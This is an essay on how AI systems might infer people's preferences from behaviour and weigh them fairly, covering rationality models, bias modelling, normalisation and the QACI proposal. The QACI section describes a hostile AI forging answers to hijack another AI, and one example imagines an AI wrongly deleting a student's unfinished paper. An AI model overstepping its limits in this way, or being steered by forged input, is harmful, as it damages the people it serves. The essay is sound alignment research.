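An AI that assumes the same β for everyone will treat Ben's preference as 2.96 times as strong as Ann's. If Ann wants A, Ben wants B and the AI adds their inferred utilities, B wins, and it would take three people who choose like Ann to outvote Ben. But Ben may simply be more careful, less tired or more used to the interface. People who answer in a hurry or in a second language could also lose influence, however much they care about the result.

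The AI also needs these mistakes to infer how strong a preference is. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons with a known β reveal more than error-free ones, which reveal only the order of the options. Similarly, *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) finds that learning players' utilities becomes impossible as their play approaches perfect rationality. If βΔ is 10, Ben will pick the worse option about once in 22,000 choices. If he makes no mistakes in 20 choices, the best-fitting value of βΔ is infinite, so an AI that used this estimate unadjusted would let his preference outweigh everyone else's.

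The same ambiguity arises when language models are trained on people's comparisons of answers, because the usual method fits one Boltzmann model to everyone's comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the resulting reward is only partly identified and depends on how the data are aggregated. Suppose Ann and Ben each compare A with B many times, and Ann picks B 27% of the time while Ben picks it 95% of the time. The pooled data favour B by 61% to 39%, so the model would learn that B is the better answer. It would learn this because Ben, who prefers B, was more consistent than Ann; if he were as careless as she is, the split would be 50–50.

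Range normalisation removes this effect. Assuming the wrong β for Ben multiplies all his inferred utilities by the same factor, and dividing them by their range cancels that factor. With only two options, Ann and Ben each get a gap of exactly 1, so their preferences count equally. But they would also count equally if Ben really did care three times as much. Normalising replaces the assumption that everyone is equally careful with the assumption that everyone has equal stakes. That seems the better default for an AI that serves many people, because it can be defended as a way to treat them equally. Giving careful people more influence over everything is hard to justify.

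The factor cancels only if a person is equally careful in all their choices. Suppose Ann's true utilities for three options are 1, 0.5 and 0, with β = 2 when she compares the first two and β = 1 when she compares the last two. An AI that assumes β = 1 throughout will infer gaps of 1 and 0.5. After range normalisation, it will put the middle option at 1/3 instead of 1/2, which could defeat a compromise she would have liked.

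Boltzmann choice is also an odd model of bounded rationality, meaning choice with limited information, time or computing power. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person would have to know the exact value of every option to make mistakes in these proportions. The paper also studies people who are still learning what is best for them and whose average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero. Without further assumptions, their behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each situation. As with the perfectly rational Ann and Ben, the AI would know each person's favourite but not how much they would mind getting the other's.

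### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose Ann wants to stop smoking but lights a cigarette after dinner 30 days in a row. A Boltzmann-rational person who preferred not to smoke would light up less than half the time, so the chance of 30 in a row would be below one in a billion. An AI that assumes random mistakes will conclude that she wants to smoke, and more such evenings will make it more confident. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by Evans and colleagues in which repeated mistakes made this kind of inference go wrong.

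*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows exactly how wrong the planner can be before the inferred utility function becomes useless. An AI that assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee of learning the right function if that assumption is wrong in any way. An AI that assumes the Boltzmann model still identifies the best policies if people take the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally, whatever the exact proportions. But to rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong only about β.

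Their tolerance for a wrong β applies to an AI serving one person, but not to one that adds Ann's utilities to Ben's. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by three doesn't change her ranking, but it triples her weight in the sum. An AI that adds utilities also has to learn more than each person's best policies, because the best compromise is often everyone's second choice.

Skalse and Abate also found that the AI must know a person's discount factor and the odds of each action's results exactly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small error in either can lead the AI to infer a ranking of policies unlike the true one, although they had presumed in 2022 that the rankings would be similar. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies, 1 means the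 reverse, and 0.5 means roughly that the rankings are unrelated. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the true and inferred functions at least 0.5 apart.

The bakery example shows how this can happen. Ann discounts by 0.9 per step, and stopping at the bakery is worth 1 to her overall, but the AI thinks her discount factor is 0.91. It could then infer a reward of −909 for entering the bakery and 1,000 for walking home from it, because −909 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 1. With her real discount factor, the same rewards add up to −909 + 0.9 × 1,000 = −9. If the AI later used these rewards with the correct factor, it would steer her away from a place she likes. Larger rewards and penalties could make the error arbitrarily large.

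Errors about the odds have similar effects. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One utility function could give 1 for all three results. Another could give −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. An AI that watched someone on the slippery floor couldn't tell these functions apart. But on a floor with good grip, where every step goes straight, stepping right gets 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

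These results concern the worst case, where one bad example rules out a guarantee. Nobody is likely to get −909 from entering a bakery and 1,000 from leaving it, and an AI that preferred small numbers would have inferred 1 and 0 instead. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions could remove many of the bad examples, as long as this doesn't also exclude the true function. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) on planners with realistic biases, in which wrong models of the planner led to large errors but better models reduced them. The theorems therefore show that a nearly correct model of the planner doesn't guarantee a nearly correct utility function, but not that an AI will usually misread people.

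An AI can infer a utility function that looks ordinary but is wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied AIs that are mistaken about which options a person had, and found that the results can be catastrophic. If Ann buys vanilla ice cream because the shop has run out of chocolate, an AI that doesn't know this will conclude that she prefers vanilla to chocolate.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also mislead an AI that has the right planner. Suppose Carol prefers A to B by only 0.01, with β = 1. She picks A 50.25% of the time, and would pick it 49.75% of the time if she had the opposite preference. After watching 1,000 of her choices, the AI would get her preference backwards more than 40% of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that every planner whose behaviour changes smoothly with the utility function has this weakness. Ignoring people with tiny utilities doesn't remove it, because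 shaping can make a reward function look large even when the preferences it represents are tiny.

If an AI adds the raw estimates, mistaking which option Carol prefers is a minor error, because her preference counts for about 0.01 either way. Range normalisation would stretch that gap to a full unit, and the AI would have little better than an even chance of adding it to the option she prefers.

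## Ways to choose among the utility functions that fit

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an AI can't infer what people want from their behaviour without some assumption about how they plan. To supply that assumption, researchers have tried a general formula, models of specific biases, planners learned from data, and people's own opinions of what they did.

### Rewarding skill and simplicity

In 2022 Kosoy proposed assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want, and that what they want is fairly simple to describe. These assumptions are part of PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a plan that Kosoy renamed Physicalist Superimitation in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The AI would look for agents that could have prevented its creation, work out which of them are its users, and infer what they wanted before it existed, so it would gain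 nothing by changing their wishes later.

To infer a person's wishes, the AI gives each candidate utility function U a probability

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(π*)],

where ∝ means "is proportional to". K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The policy the person actually follows is π*, while π is a policy drawn at random from some fixed distribution. U(π) is the expected utility, by the standard of U, if the person followed π instead. The denominator is therefore the chance that a random policy does at least as well by U as the person does. The smaller that chance, the more skilful the person is at achieving U, and the more probable U becomes.

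Suppose one utility function that fits Ann's behaviour takes 50 bits to describe, and a random policy would do as well as Ann by that standard with probability 2⁻³⁰. The utility function's score is 2⁻⁵⁰ × 2³⁰ = 2⁻²⁰. A second utility function takes 55 bits, but a random policy would match her with probability only 2⁻³⁴, so its score is 2⁻⁵⁵ × 2³⁴ = 2⁻²¹. The first score is twice the second, so if these are the only candidates, the AI gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and has to take both into account when it acts.

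The formula has no separate term for a planner, so it gives very different results for the previous section's five readings of Ben. Ben picked plan B. If a random policy picks each of the four plans equally often, the readings compare as follows.

| Reading of Ben | His utilities for A, B, C, D | Chance that a random plan does at least as well | Credit for skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reading: likes B and C | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
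| Wants "do what I did" | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Opposite of "do what I did" | 0, −1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Wants nothing | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| True reading reversed | 0, −1, −1, 0 | 1 | 0 bits |

Utility functions under which Ben does the worst thing for himself get no credit, so they fall far behind over many choices. But a utility function that says "do what I did" gets more credit than Ben's true one, and only its longer description can keep it from being chosen. For example, someone who takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a mixed basket may want exactly that sequence, but "red things" is a shorter description and fits almost as well.

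The formula considers only which policies do at least as well as the person's, not how much better or worse they are, which is a weakness for an AI that serves several people. Ann picked plan A, so the chance for her is 1/4 whether plan B is worth 0, 0.1 or 0.9 to her, but the AI's choice between A and B depends on that value. Only the description length can separate these cases, and the simplest utility function is probably the one that gives B a value of 0.

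A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised a related problem that proved one of the essay's conjectures false. If a utility function is changed to zero after some action that the agent never takes, the agent's policy can still be the best one under the new function. Kosoy expects the inferred function to be somewhat ambiguous for imperfect agents, but suspects that the AI can settle the ambiguity arbitrarily, or perhaps by a cautious rule. That may be fine for one user, but with Ann and Ben, an arbitrary choice can decide which of them gets their favourite plan.

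### When a simple reading is the wrong one

Readers of a 2022 summary of PreDCA raised two further objections. One concerns a version of "do what I did" in which a person wants only to act exactly as their own brain would. Suppose Ben makes a long series of choices among four options and always takes one of the two he likes. Each choice adds 1 bit of credit to the true reading, which narrows the options to two, and 2 bits to the brain-copying reading, which predicts the exact option. A description of Ben's brain is long, but its length doesn't grow with the number of choices. If the brain-copying reading takes a million more bits to describe than the true reading, it will have the higher score after a million choices, and each later choice will double its weight relative to the true reading.

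This calculation assumes that random policies are uniform over all sequences of actions. A commenter pointed out in reply that Kosoy intends a simplicity prior, under which policies with shorter programs are more probable. If the shortest program that behaves like Ben is a million bits long, a random policy drawn from this prior copies him with a probability of roughly 2 to the minus one million. The brain-copying reading can then gain at most about a million bits, and it loses roughly as many for the length of its description, so its net score is about zero at best. A simpler utility function can score higher, because the policies that would outperform Ben by its standard are too complex to be likely.

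The reply works only if no simple policy outperforms Ben. A program that searches every possible plan for the best one is short, though no computer could finish running it. If such programs count as simple policies, Ben looks much less skilful than he is. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised this problem for a later measure called ADAM. The answer was that a version of ADAM that ignores running time is only a toy model, and a realistic version must take into account the amount of computation required.

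Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to compute in general. Supporters of PreDCA answer that the AI would estimate it more and more accurately, as it would the plan's other quantities that nobody can calculate exactly.

The other objection is that preferring simpler utility functions can favour a crude measure of happiness. One utility function might measure happiness by certain chemical states in the brain. A more considered one would give no credit for putting everyone's brain in a vat and keeping it in those states. An ordinary person's behaviour fits both about equally well, since few people ever have the option of living in a vat, so the chemical version is favoured because it is simpler. If it takes 40 bits to specify and the considered version takes 60, the odds are 2²⁰ to 1 in its favour, or about a million to one.

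Nobody answered this objection in the discussion where it appeared. Some who favour PreDCA expect simplicity to help, because a utility function that includes a person's biases should take longer to describe than one without them. But favouring simplicity also removes refinements the person would want to keep. The considered version could recover if people's policies, which cover situations they haven't met, included refusing the vat. But U(π) is an average over everything that might happen to a person, so a situation that almost never arises hardly changes it.

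PreDCA had a separate problem with misery. It relies on a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* to let an AI work out which programs the physical world is running, including those that make up a person's mind. In its original form, the theory required that running more computations never makes things worse for an agent, so the destruction of everything was always the worst possible outcome. The theory therefore couldn't represent the ordinary people in Yudkowsky's example of the trolls, because those people would rather have nothing than Hell. When asked how such a theory could model people, who can easily imagine fates worse than death, Kosoy answered that she didn't know. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents new definitions that remove the requirement.

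### Modelling particular biases

An AI could use what psychologists know about the mistakes people make instead of a general measure of skill. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model of people who may hold false beliefs and may give too much weight to whatever is near. The model relies mainly on hyperbolic discounting, which divides the utility of something d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. People who discount like this may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

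In their example, a woman sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and ends up eating there. Wanting the café doesn't explain where she ate, and wanting doughnuts doesn't explain her route, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started. Her behavior makes sense if she wanted the café and didn't foresee the temptation. The paper calls such a person naive. A sophisticated person with the same tastes would foresee the temptation and take a longer route to avoid the shop.

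Suppose Ann gets a utility of 6 from a doughnut, k is 1, and she starts five steps from the doughnut shop and seven from the café. At that distance the doughnut is worth 6/6 = 1 to her, so if she heads for the café, its utility must be above 8. When she is one step from the shop and three from the café, the doughnut is worth 6/2 = 3, so if she now gives in, the café's utility must be below 12. From these two choices, the AI can infer that she prefers the café and that its utility to her is between 8 and 12. It needs this rough measure of how much she prefers the café to weigh her wishes against Ben's. If it took her choice of the doughnut at face value, it would wrongly count her as favoring the doughnut shop in a vote about lunch.

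The estimate's accuracy depends on the model of her impatience. If k were 0.5, the same walk would put the café between about 7.7 and 10. Evans and colleagues infer k from behavior rather than fixing it in advance. They start with a range of possible utilities, beliefs, levels of impatience and amounts of random error, and use Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain what the person did.

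To test the model, they also showed the walks to human judges. In one experiment, a person ate at the doughnut shop on two days out of three, and on the third took the long way round to the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 judges agreed. Under a model without impatience, the same walks would imply a preference for doughnuts. The judges' answers support the claim that people don't simply equate the most frequent choice with the favourite. They are weak evidence that people would infer a preference for the café, because the margin of error of 7 points includes an even split.

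A further experiment showed how easily the same behavior can be explained by either beliefs or wishes. The judges saw the long walk to the café again, but this time the map also had a closed noodle shop. Many suggested that the walker wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. Explanations based on beliefs or simple preferences were more common than those based on temptation.

Evans and colleagues say that one priority for later work is to find a standard for such algorithms other than human judgement. If people share a mistaken view of each other, a model that matches their judgements will make the same mistake.

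The approach also works only if the list of biases includes the right one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who allows a month for a paper that should take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. An AI whose list included only impatience might conclude that the student enjoyed the late nights of writing. It could then delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

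### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance by training a neural network to imitate how a person plans. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they still needed assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, which they admit is a strong condition, since people may have different habits in different areas of life. They then tried two ways to resolve the remaining ambiguity. In the first, they gave the network 7,000 tasks labelled with what the simulated person wanted, and 1,000 in which it had to infer this. In the second, they gave it no labels but first trained it to imitate a perfect planner, assuming that people are close to rational.

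The tasks used random 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Twelve kinds of simulated people moved around these grids. Six chose without random error: a perfect planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two who were over- or underconfident about where their steps would take them. The other six were the same planners with random error added. The researchers measured what share of the maximum reward an AI would earn if it planned perfectly for the utility function it had inferred. The table gives results for four of the twelve kinds and the average for all twelve.

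| Simulated person | Network assumes perfect choice | Network assumes Boltzmann choice | Planner learned, some wishes known | Planner learned, no wishes known | Exact planner, assumes perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Naive discounter | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Naive discounter with random error | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
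| Overconfident with random error | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 8.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. Shah and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the gain is small compared with what the AI loses by using a neural network, which plans only approximately, instead of an exact method. The results support this for the six people without random error. The exact planner came first for all of them, even though it had the wrong model for five. But because it ignored random error, the exact planner earned less than 9% for two of the people with random error, for whom the learned planners did well.

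When the network learned the planner and the wishes together, without first learning to imitate a perfect planner, it earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet it was the best at predicting what people would do after the researchers moved the walls. It predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that first learned to imitate a perfect planner. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of the moves, though it earned 98.1% of the reward. A company could therefore test such a system on fresh data, find that it predicted users very well, and still know almost nothing about what they wanted.

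In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked whether a person's biases would make them harder to understand if an AI knew those biases exactly. They simulated people with several biases, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. In small random environments, every type of bias but one could, at the right strength, make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses.

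One of their tests used a driving simulator with four possible sets of preferences about speed and safety. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the AI learned almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged if they didn't. Watching them gave the AI about one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities. Ann's doughnut was informative for the same reason. If she had walked straight to the café without any impatience, the AI would have learned that its utility was above 6, but not that it was below 12.

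Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But the benefit depends on the robot having a model of the bias. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. Assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength usually worked much better than assuming Boltzmann-rationality, and for short-sighted people, even the wrong model of short-sightedness worked better.

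Keeping the prior is a sensible fallback for a robot with one user, but it can be unfair to someone who shares an AI with others. If the AI's prior treats all four plans as equally good for Ben, his expected utility is the same for each, so he has no effect on which plan has the highest sum. People whose habits researchers have studied least would be most likely to lose their say this way.

All of this evidence comes from simulations, because checking an inference about real people requires knowing what they truly wanted. As Chan and colleagues point out, researchers would have to infer that from what people did or said, using the same kind of assumptions they were trying to test. The study by Shah and colleagues used 7,000 tasks in which people's wishes were known. Outside a simulator, someone would have to decide what people wanted in each task, which raises the same problem.

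### Using people's own judgements

Armstrong responds to his own theorem by stating openly what counts as a preference. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he locates preferences in people's mental models of the world. When people think about an outcome, they label it as good or bad, or as something they want or would be embarrassed by. He starts from these labels. Someone planning a trip to the cinema may imagine going with a friend and going alone, and think the first better. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because it concerns only a small part of the world.

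This allows an AI to treat regret as evidence. Suppose the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of the first of the two readings of Ann, and after one of her choices she thinks it was a mistake. If the probability that she would think so is 10% under the first reading and 80% under the second, the odds become 2 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.8, or 1 to 4, so the second reading is now more probable. But these percentages come from a normative assumption that people tend to regret choices that go against their wishes.

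Armstrong knows that people say things they don't mean, in court or to be polite. He argues that when people know they are lying, it is because they notice that what they say differs from what they think, so the AI should look for the thought. Watching from outside wouldn't be enough, so the AI would have to find and read these mental models, which he considers the most important part of the project. Kosoy's theory also takes into account the computations a person's mind performs, as well as the resulting actions.

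Even an AI with perfect access to people's thoughts would find values that Armstrong describes as contradictory, changeable, easy to manipulate and underdefined. He regards only the last problem as really hard. For example, people may think that they should resist tyrants and also that they should put up with elected governments they dislike. If they have never considered an elected leader who starts to behave like a dictator, they have no preference about that case for the AI to discover. Armstrong would rather an AI avoid futures so strange that most of our moral categories stop working, because he thinks a very bad outcome there is more likely than a very good one.

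To resolve contradictions among a person's preferences, he proposes default rules that the person's views about those preferences can override. The AI would add up preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. It would combine preferences about the person's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, in a way that avoids sacrificing too much of any one of them. He prefers this to asking people to make their values consistent, because the easiest way to do that is to want very little. But adding up even one person's partial preferences requires a common scale, just as weighing Ann's preferences against Ben's does.

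Of these approaches, explicit assumptions about judgement seem the most suitable for an AI with many users, because people can see them and argue with them. Most users could say whether they regret smoking, while few could dispute the length of a program. These assumptions should be combined with models of known biases, since regret is itself biased. People feel it more after bad luck, and some are ashamed of things they have every reason to enjoy. The AI would also have to allow for differences in temperament. Otherwise, if Ann often thinks she was wrong and Ben never does, it would correct many of her choices and treat all of his habits as things he truly wants.

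## Weighing hypotheses about what people want

Even after an AI has allowed for Ann's habits, biases and regrets, several utility functions will usually still fit her behaviour. The AI then has to act on several hypotheses about what she wants, each with its own probability. The most common proposal is to average a policy's utility across the hypotheses, weighting each hypothesis by its probability. The wiki entry *value learning* credits this proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*.

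### When stakes outweigh probability

Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that Ann wants x and a 20% chance that she wants y. If she wants x, getting it is worth 1 to her and y is worth 0. If she wants y, getting it is worth 10 and x is worth 0. Option x scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and option y scores 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the AI picks y although she probably wants x. If the AI first range-normalises each hypothesis, rescaling its utilities so that the worst option is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the scores become 0.8 and 0.2, and the AI picks x.

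The right answer depends on where the 10 came from. Suppose the hypotheses differ only about the weather. Ann is going for a walk, and the AI can pack her a cake (x) or a jacket (y). If it stays dry, the cake is worth 1 to her, and if it pours, the jacket is worth 10. Ann has the same utility function in both cases, so the 10 means she minds getting soaked ten times as much as missing the cake. An AI that normalised each hypothesis separately would ignore this and pack the cake.

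If the hypotheses differ about Ann's tastes, their utilities may not be comparable, because each inferred utility function has an arbitrary unit. But hypotheses about one person usually agree on most of what she wants, and the AI can use something they agree on to set a common unit. Suppose the AI is booking a trip for Ann. It is 51% sure that she would pay $10 extra to fly and 49% sure that she is afraid of flying and would pay $100 extra to take the train. If a dollar is worth about the same to her under both hypotheses, flying scores 0.51 × $10 = $5.10 and the train scores 0.49 × $100 = $49. Dollars work better here than for comparing different people, because both hypotheses are about Ann's money.

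Philosophers face the same choice when they ask how someone should act who is unsure which moral theory is right. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends averaging across theories wherever it is possible, by choosing the option with the highest expected choice-worthiness. Choice-worthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option. One rival the paper argues against is My Favourite Theory, the view that people should follow whichever theory seems most probable. An AI that followed only its most probable hypothesis about Ann would book the flight, even if she would pay $10,000 to avoid flying under a less probable hypothesis.

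Averaging can let a very improbable theory decide the outcome, which philosophers call fanaticism. Range-normalising each hypothesis prevents this, because no hypothesis can then add more than its probability to the average. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) argues that the right method depends on how much information the theories provide. It treats theories that only rank options separately from theories that also measure the gaps between them, and for the second kind it discusses a method based on variance.

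This suggests that an AI should average directly across hypotheses that have a common unit and normalise those that don't. An AI that is unsure about both the facts and Ann's tastes could fix one scale for each utility function she might have, and keep that scale whatever the facts turn out to be. The jacket would then still be worth ten times as much as the cake.

The choice of normalisation also matters. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* gives a version of random dictatorship normalisation for hypotheses with different probabilities. This version counts probable hypotheses twice, just as the method counts majorities twice. In the example of x and y, when the AI follows a randomly drawn hypothesis, Ann loses an average of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if she wants x and 10 − 2 = 8 if she wants y. The AI divides her utilities by these losses, so the weighted scores are 0.8 × 1/0.2 = 4 for x and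 0.2 × 10/8 = 0.25 for y. The score for x is 16 times the score for y, although the AI thinks it only four times as likely that she wants x.

### Rescaling before or after averaging

With several people, the AI can normalise each hypothesis about a person before averaging, or average first and normalise the result. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that Ann wants x and a 40% chance that she wants y, and it is certain that Ben wants y. Each person gets utility 1 from the option they want and 0 from the other. These utilities already run from 0 to 1 under every hypothesis, so normalising them before averaging leaves them unchanged. Ann's expected utility is 0.6 from x and 0.4 from y, a gap of 0.2, while Ben's gap is 1. Option y wins by 1.4 to 0.6, and it would take five people like Ann to produce a tie with Ben.

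If the AI normalises after averaging, it stretches the gap between Ann's utilities for x and y from 0.2 to 1. Her utilities are then 1 for x and 0 for y, Ben's are the reverse, and the options tie.

The argument for rescaling afterwards is that Ann's gap is small because the AI knows little about her, not because she cares little. An AI will tend to know most about people who use it often and behave as its models predict. If it knew what those people wanted with certainty and what everyone else wanted with 60% confidence, each of the others would have a fifth as much influence.

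Against this, y is never the worse choice. If Ann wants x, each option satisfies one person. If she wants y, then y satisfies both people and x satisfies neither. An AI that treats the options as tied ignores this, and tossing a coin between them is a poor way to help Ann:

| What the AI does | Ann's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks y | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
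| Tosses a coin between x and y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Asks Ann, then tosses a coin only if she wants x | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The coin toss halves Ben's expected utility and raises Ann's by only 0.1. If the AI were 51% sure that Ann wanted x, it would have to multiply her gap by 50, and her vote would be little more than a guess. Asking Ann what she wants is much better, because both people then have an expected utility of 0.7 and the total doesn't fall.

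When the AI can't find out more, normalising before averaging seems the better order for a single decision. Over many decisions it could be unfair, since the people the AI understands least would keep losing. Ann has a complaint if she loses year after year because nobody bothered to learn what she wants, whereas giving a moral theory little influence because you doubt it wrongs nobody. Designers could record how often each group gets its way and collect better information about the groups that rarely do.

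### Splitting hypotheses and counting people

The AI can always describe a possibility in more detail. For example, it could split the 40% hypothesis that Ann wants y into two 20% hypotheses, one in which she is left-handed and one in which she is right-handed. If her utility U is the same in both, they add 0.2 × U + 0.2 × U = 0.4 × U to the score. This is the same as before the split, because the probability is divided between the two hypotheses. By contrast, a second person who wanted y would add their own utility to the score at full weight.

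Under My Favourite Theory, the AI acts on the single most probable hypothesis, so splitting a hypothesis can change what it does. If the AI splits the 60% hypothesis that Ann wants x into two 30% hypotheses, the most probable single hypothesis becomes that she wants y.

Normalising can bring the problem back when the utilities differ between the cases a hypothesis covers. Suppose one hypothesis about Ann covers two equally likely cases. In one, x is worth 0 to her and y is worth 4. In the other, x is worth 2 and y is worth 0. On average, x is worth 1 and y is worth 2. If the AI range-normalises the hypothesis as a whole, y is ahead by 1 unit. If it normalises each case separately, y is ahead by 1 in one case and behind by 1 in the other, so the options tie. One desirable property, according to a commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, is that the result doesn't depend on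 how we group the utility functions. Averaging has this property once the scales are fixed, but loses it if we choose a new scale for every group.

Hypotheses can also differ in how many people exist. Say there is a 90% chance that the AI's choice affects 10 people, who all want x, and a 10% chance that it affects 1,000 people, who all want y. If the AI adds up everyone's utilities, x scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and y scores 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. If it instead averages their utilities within each hypothesis, x wins by 0.9 to 0.1.

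Adding people's utilities gives each person the same weight whichever hypothesis is true, but it gives more influence to hypotheses in which more people exist. A one-in-a-million chance that a billion people exist and want something would outweigh 900 people who certainly exist and want the opposite.

Taking averages avoids this but makes the choice depend on irrelevant people. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* explains that if a view averages over a population whose size can vary, which of two additions is better can depend on who already exists. The AI would have a similar problem. Suppose it discovers that if the larger group exists, so do 9,000 people on a distant planet, who don't care about x or y. The average utility of y under that hypothesis falls from 1 to 0.1, and y's score falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The AI would therefore need to know how many people live on distant planets before deciding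 what to do for people here.

Adding utilities therefore seems better than averaging them, as long as something limits the influence of unlikely hypotheses that involve very many people. If the designers fix in advance the list of people the AI serves, every hypothesis has the same number of people, and adding and averaging lead to the same choice. But a fixed list excludes people who don't exist yet, and it doesn't help if the AI is unsure which beings have wishes.

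### A simulated deliberation under each hypothesis

In a proposal called question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), the AI works out separately, for each hypothesis about the world, what a person would say after thinking for as long as they needed. Leake and Persson present the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*.

Before anyone switches on the AI, a person creates a huge random file on a computer. The AI later looks for this file among all the universes that a computer program could describe. Each way of locating the file is a hypothesis about which universe the AI is in and where the person is in that universe. The AI then considers what the person would have written if the file had instead contained a question, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.

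In a companion dialogue, Leake suggests giving the simulated person about a week to answer. The answer can include a request to run the week again with a new message in the file, so the person can pass notes to another copy of themselves and deliberate for as long as they need. The final answer is a formula that gives each action a score between 0 and 1. The AI can't manipulate the person, because the simulated weeks start from a moment before the AI existed. No computer could carry out the calculation exactly, so the AI would have to make good guesses about the result.

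Different hypotheses can produce different scoring functions. Leake and Persson tentatively combine these functions by averaging them, weighting each by the probability of its hypothesis. As an alternative, they mention Rose, a bargaining method that might make threats less effective.

They also adjust the weights so that a hypothesis doesn't lose influence just because its answer is hard to find. For example, if the AI can locate the file equally well in two universes but can find the answer much more easily in one, it still gives both answers equal weight. Without this adjustment, a long and complicated deliberation could count for less than a hasty one.

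Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 stops any hypothesis from having unlimited influence, but it doesn't give all hypotheses equal influence. If the person's answer under one hypothesis scores action x at 0.6 and action y at 0.5, and the answer under another scores them at 0 and 1, the second has ten times the effect on the choice. The dialogue suggests several remedies, such as treating extreme scores as less probable or giving each scoring function a fixed total to distribute among the actions.

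Exaggerated scores matter because the AI might mistake a random pattern somewhere in the universe for the file or the answer. Leake hopes that the correct scoring functions will outweigh such noise in the AI's average. Deliberate forgeries are a harder problem. An alien superintelligence, or a hostile AI on Earth, might plant a fake answer designed to make the AI serve the forger's goals.

### Drawing one hypothesis at random

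Cleo Nardo, who discussed the proposal with Leake, suggested drawing one hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and choosing the best policy according to that hypothesis alone. Suppose 5% of the probability is on malign hypotheses, in which a hostile agent controls the answer. Drawing one hypothesis gives a 95% chance of a policy that no hostile agent has influenced, whereas averaging always gives hostile agents some influence. Nardo thought drawing might therefore be safer but wasn't sure.

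Whether it is safer depends on the scores. In the table below, the malign hypotheses give their own plan the highest possible score and everything else 0, while the benign hypotheses give that plan 0.

| Scores | Chance of the hostile plan if the AI averages | Chance if it draws one hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| No upper limit; benign hypotheses give one good plan 1 | 100% | 5% |
| Between 0 and 1; benign hypotheses all give the same good plan 1 | 0% | 5% |
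| Between 0 and 1; 95 benign hypotheses each give 1 to a different plan and 0 to the rest | 100% | 5% |
| As in the row above, but each gives the others' favourite plans 0.5 | 0% | 5% |

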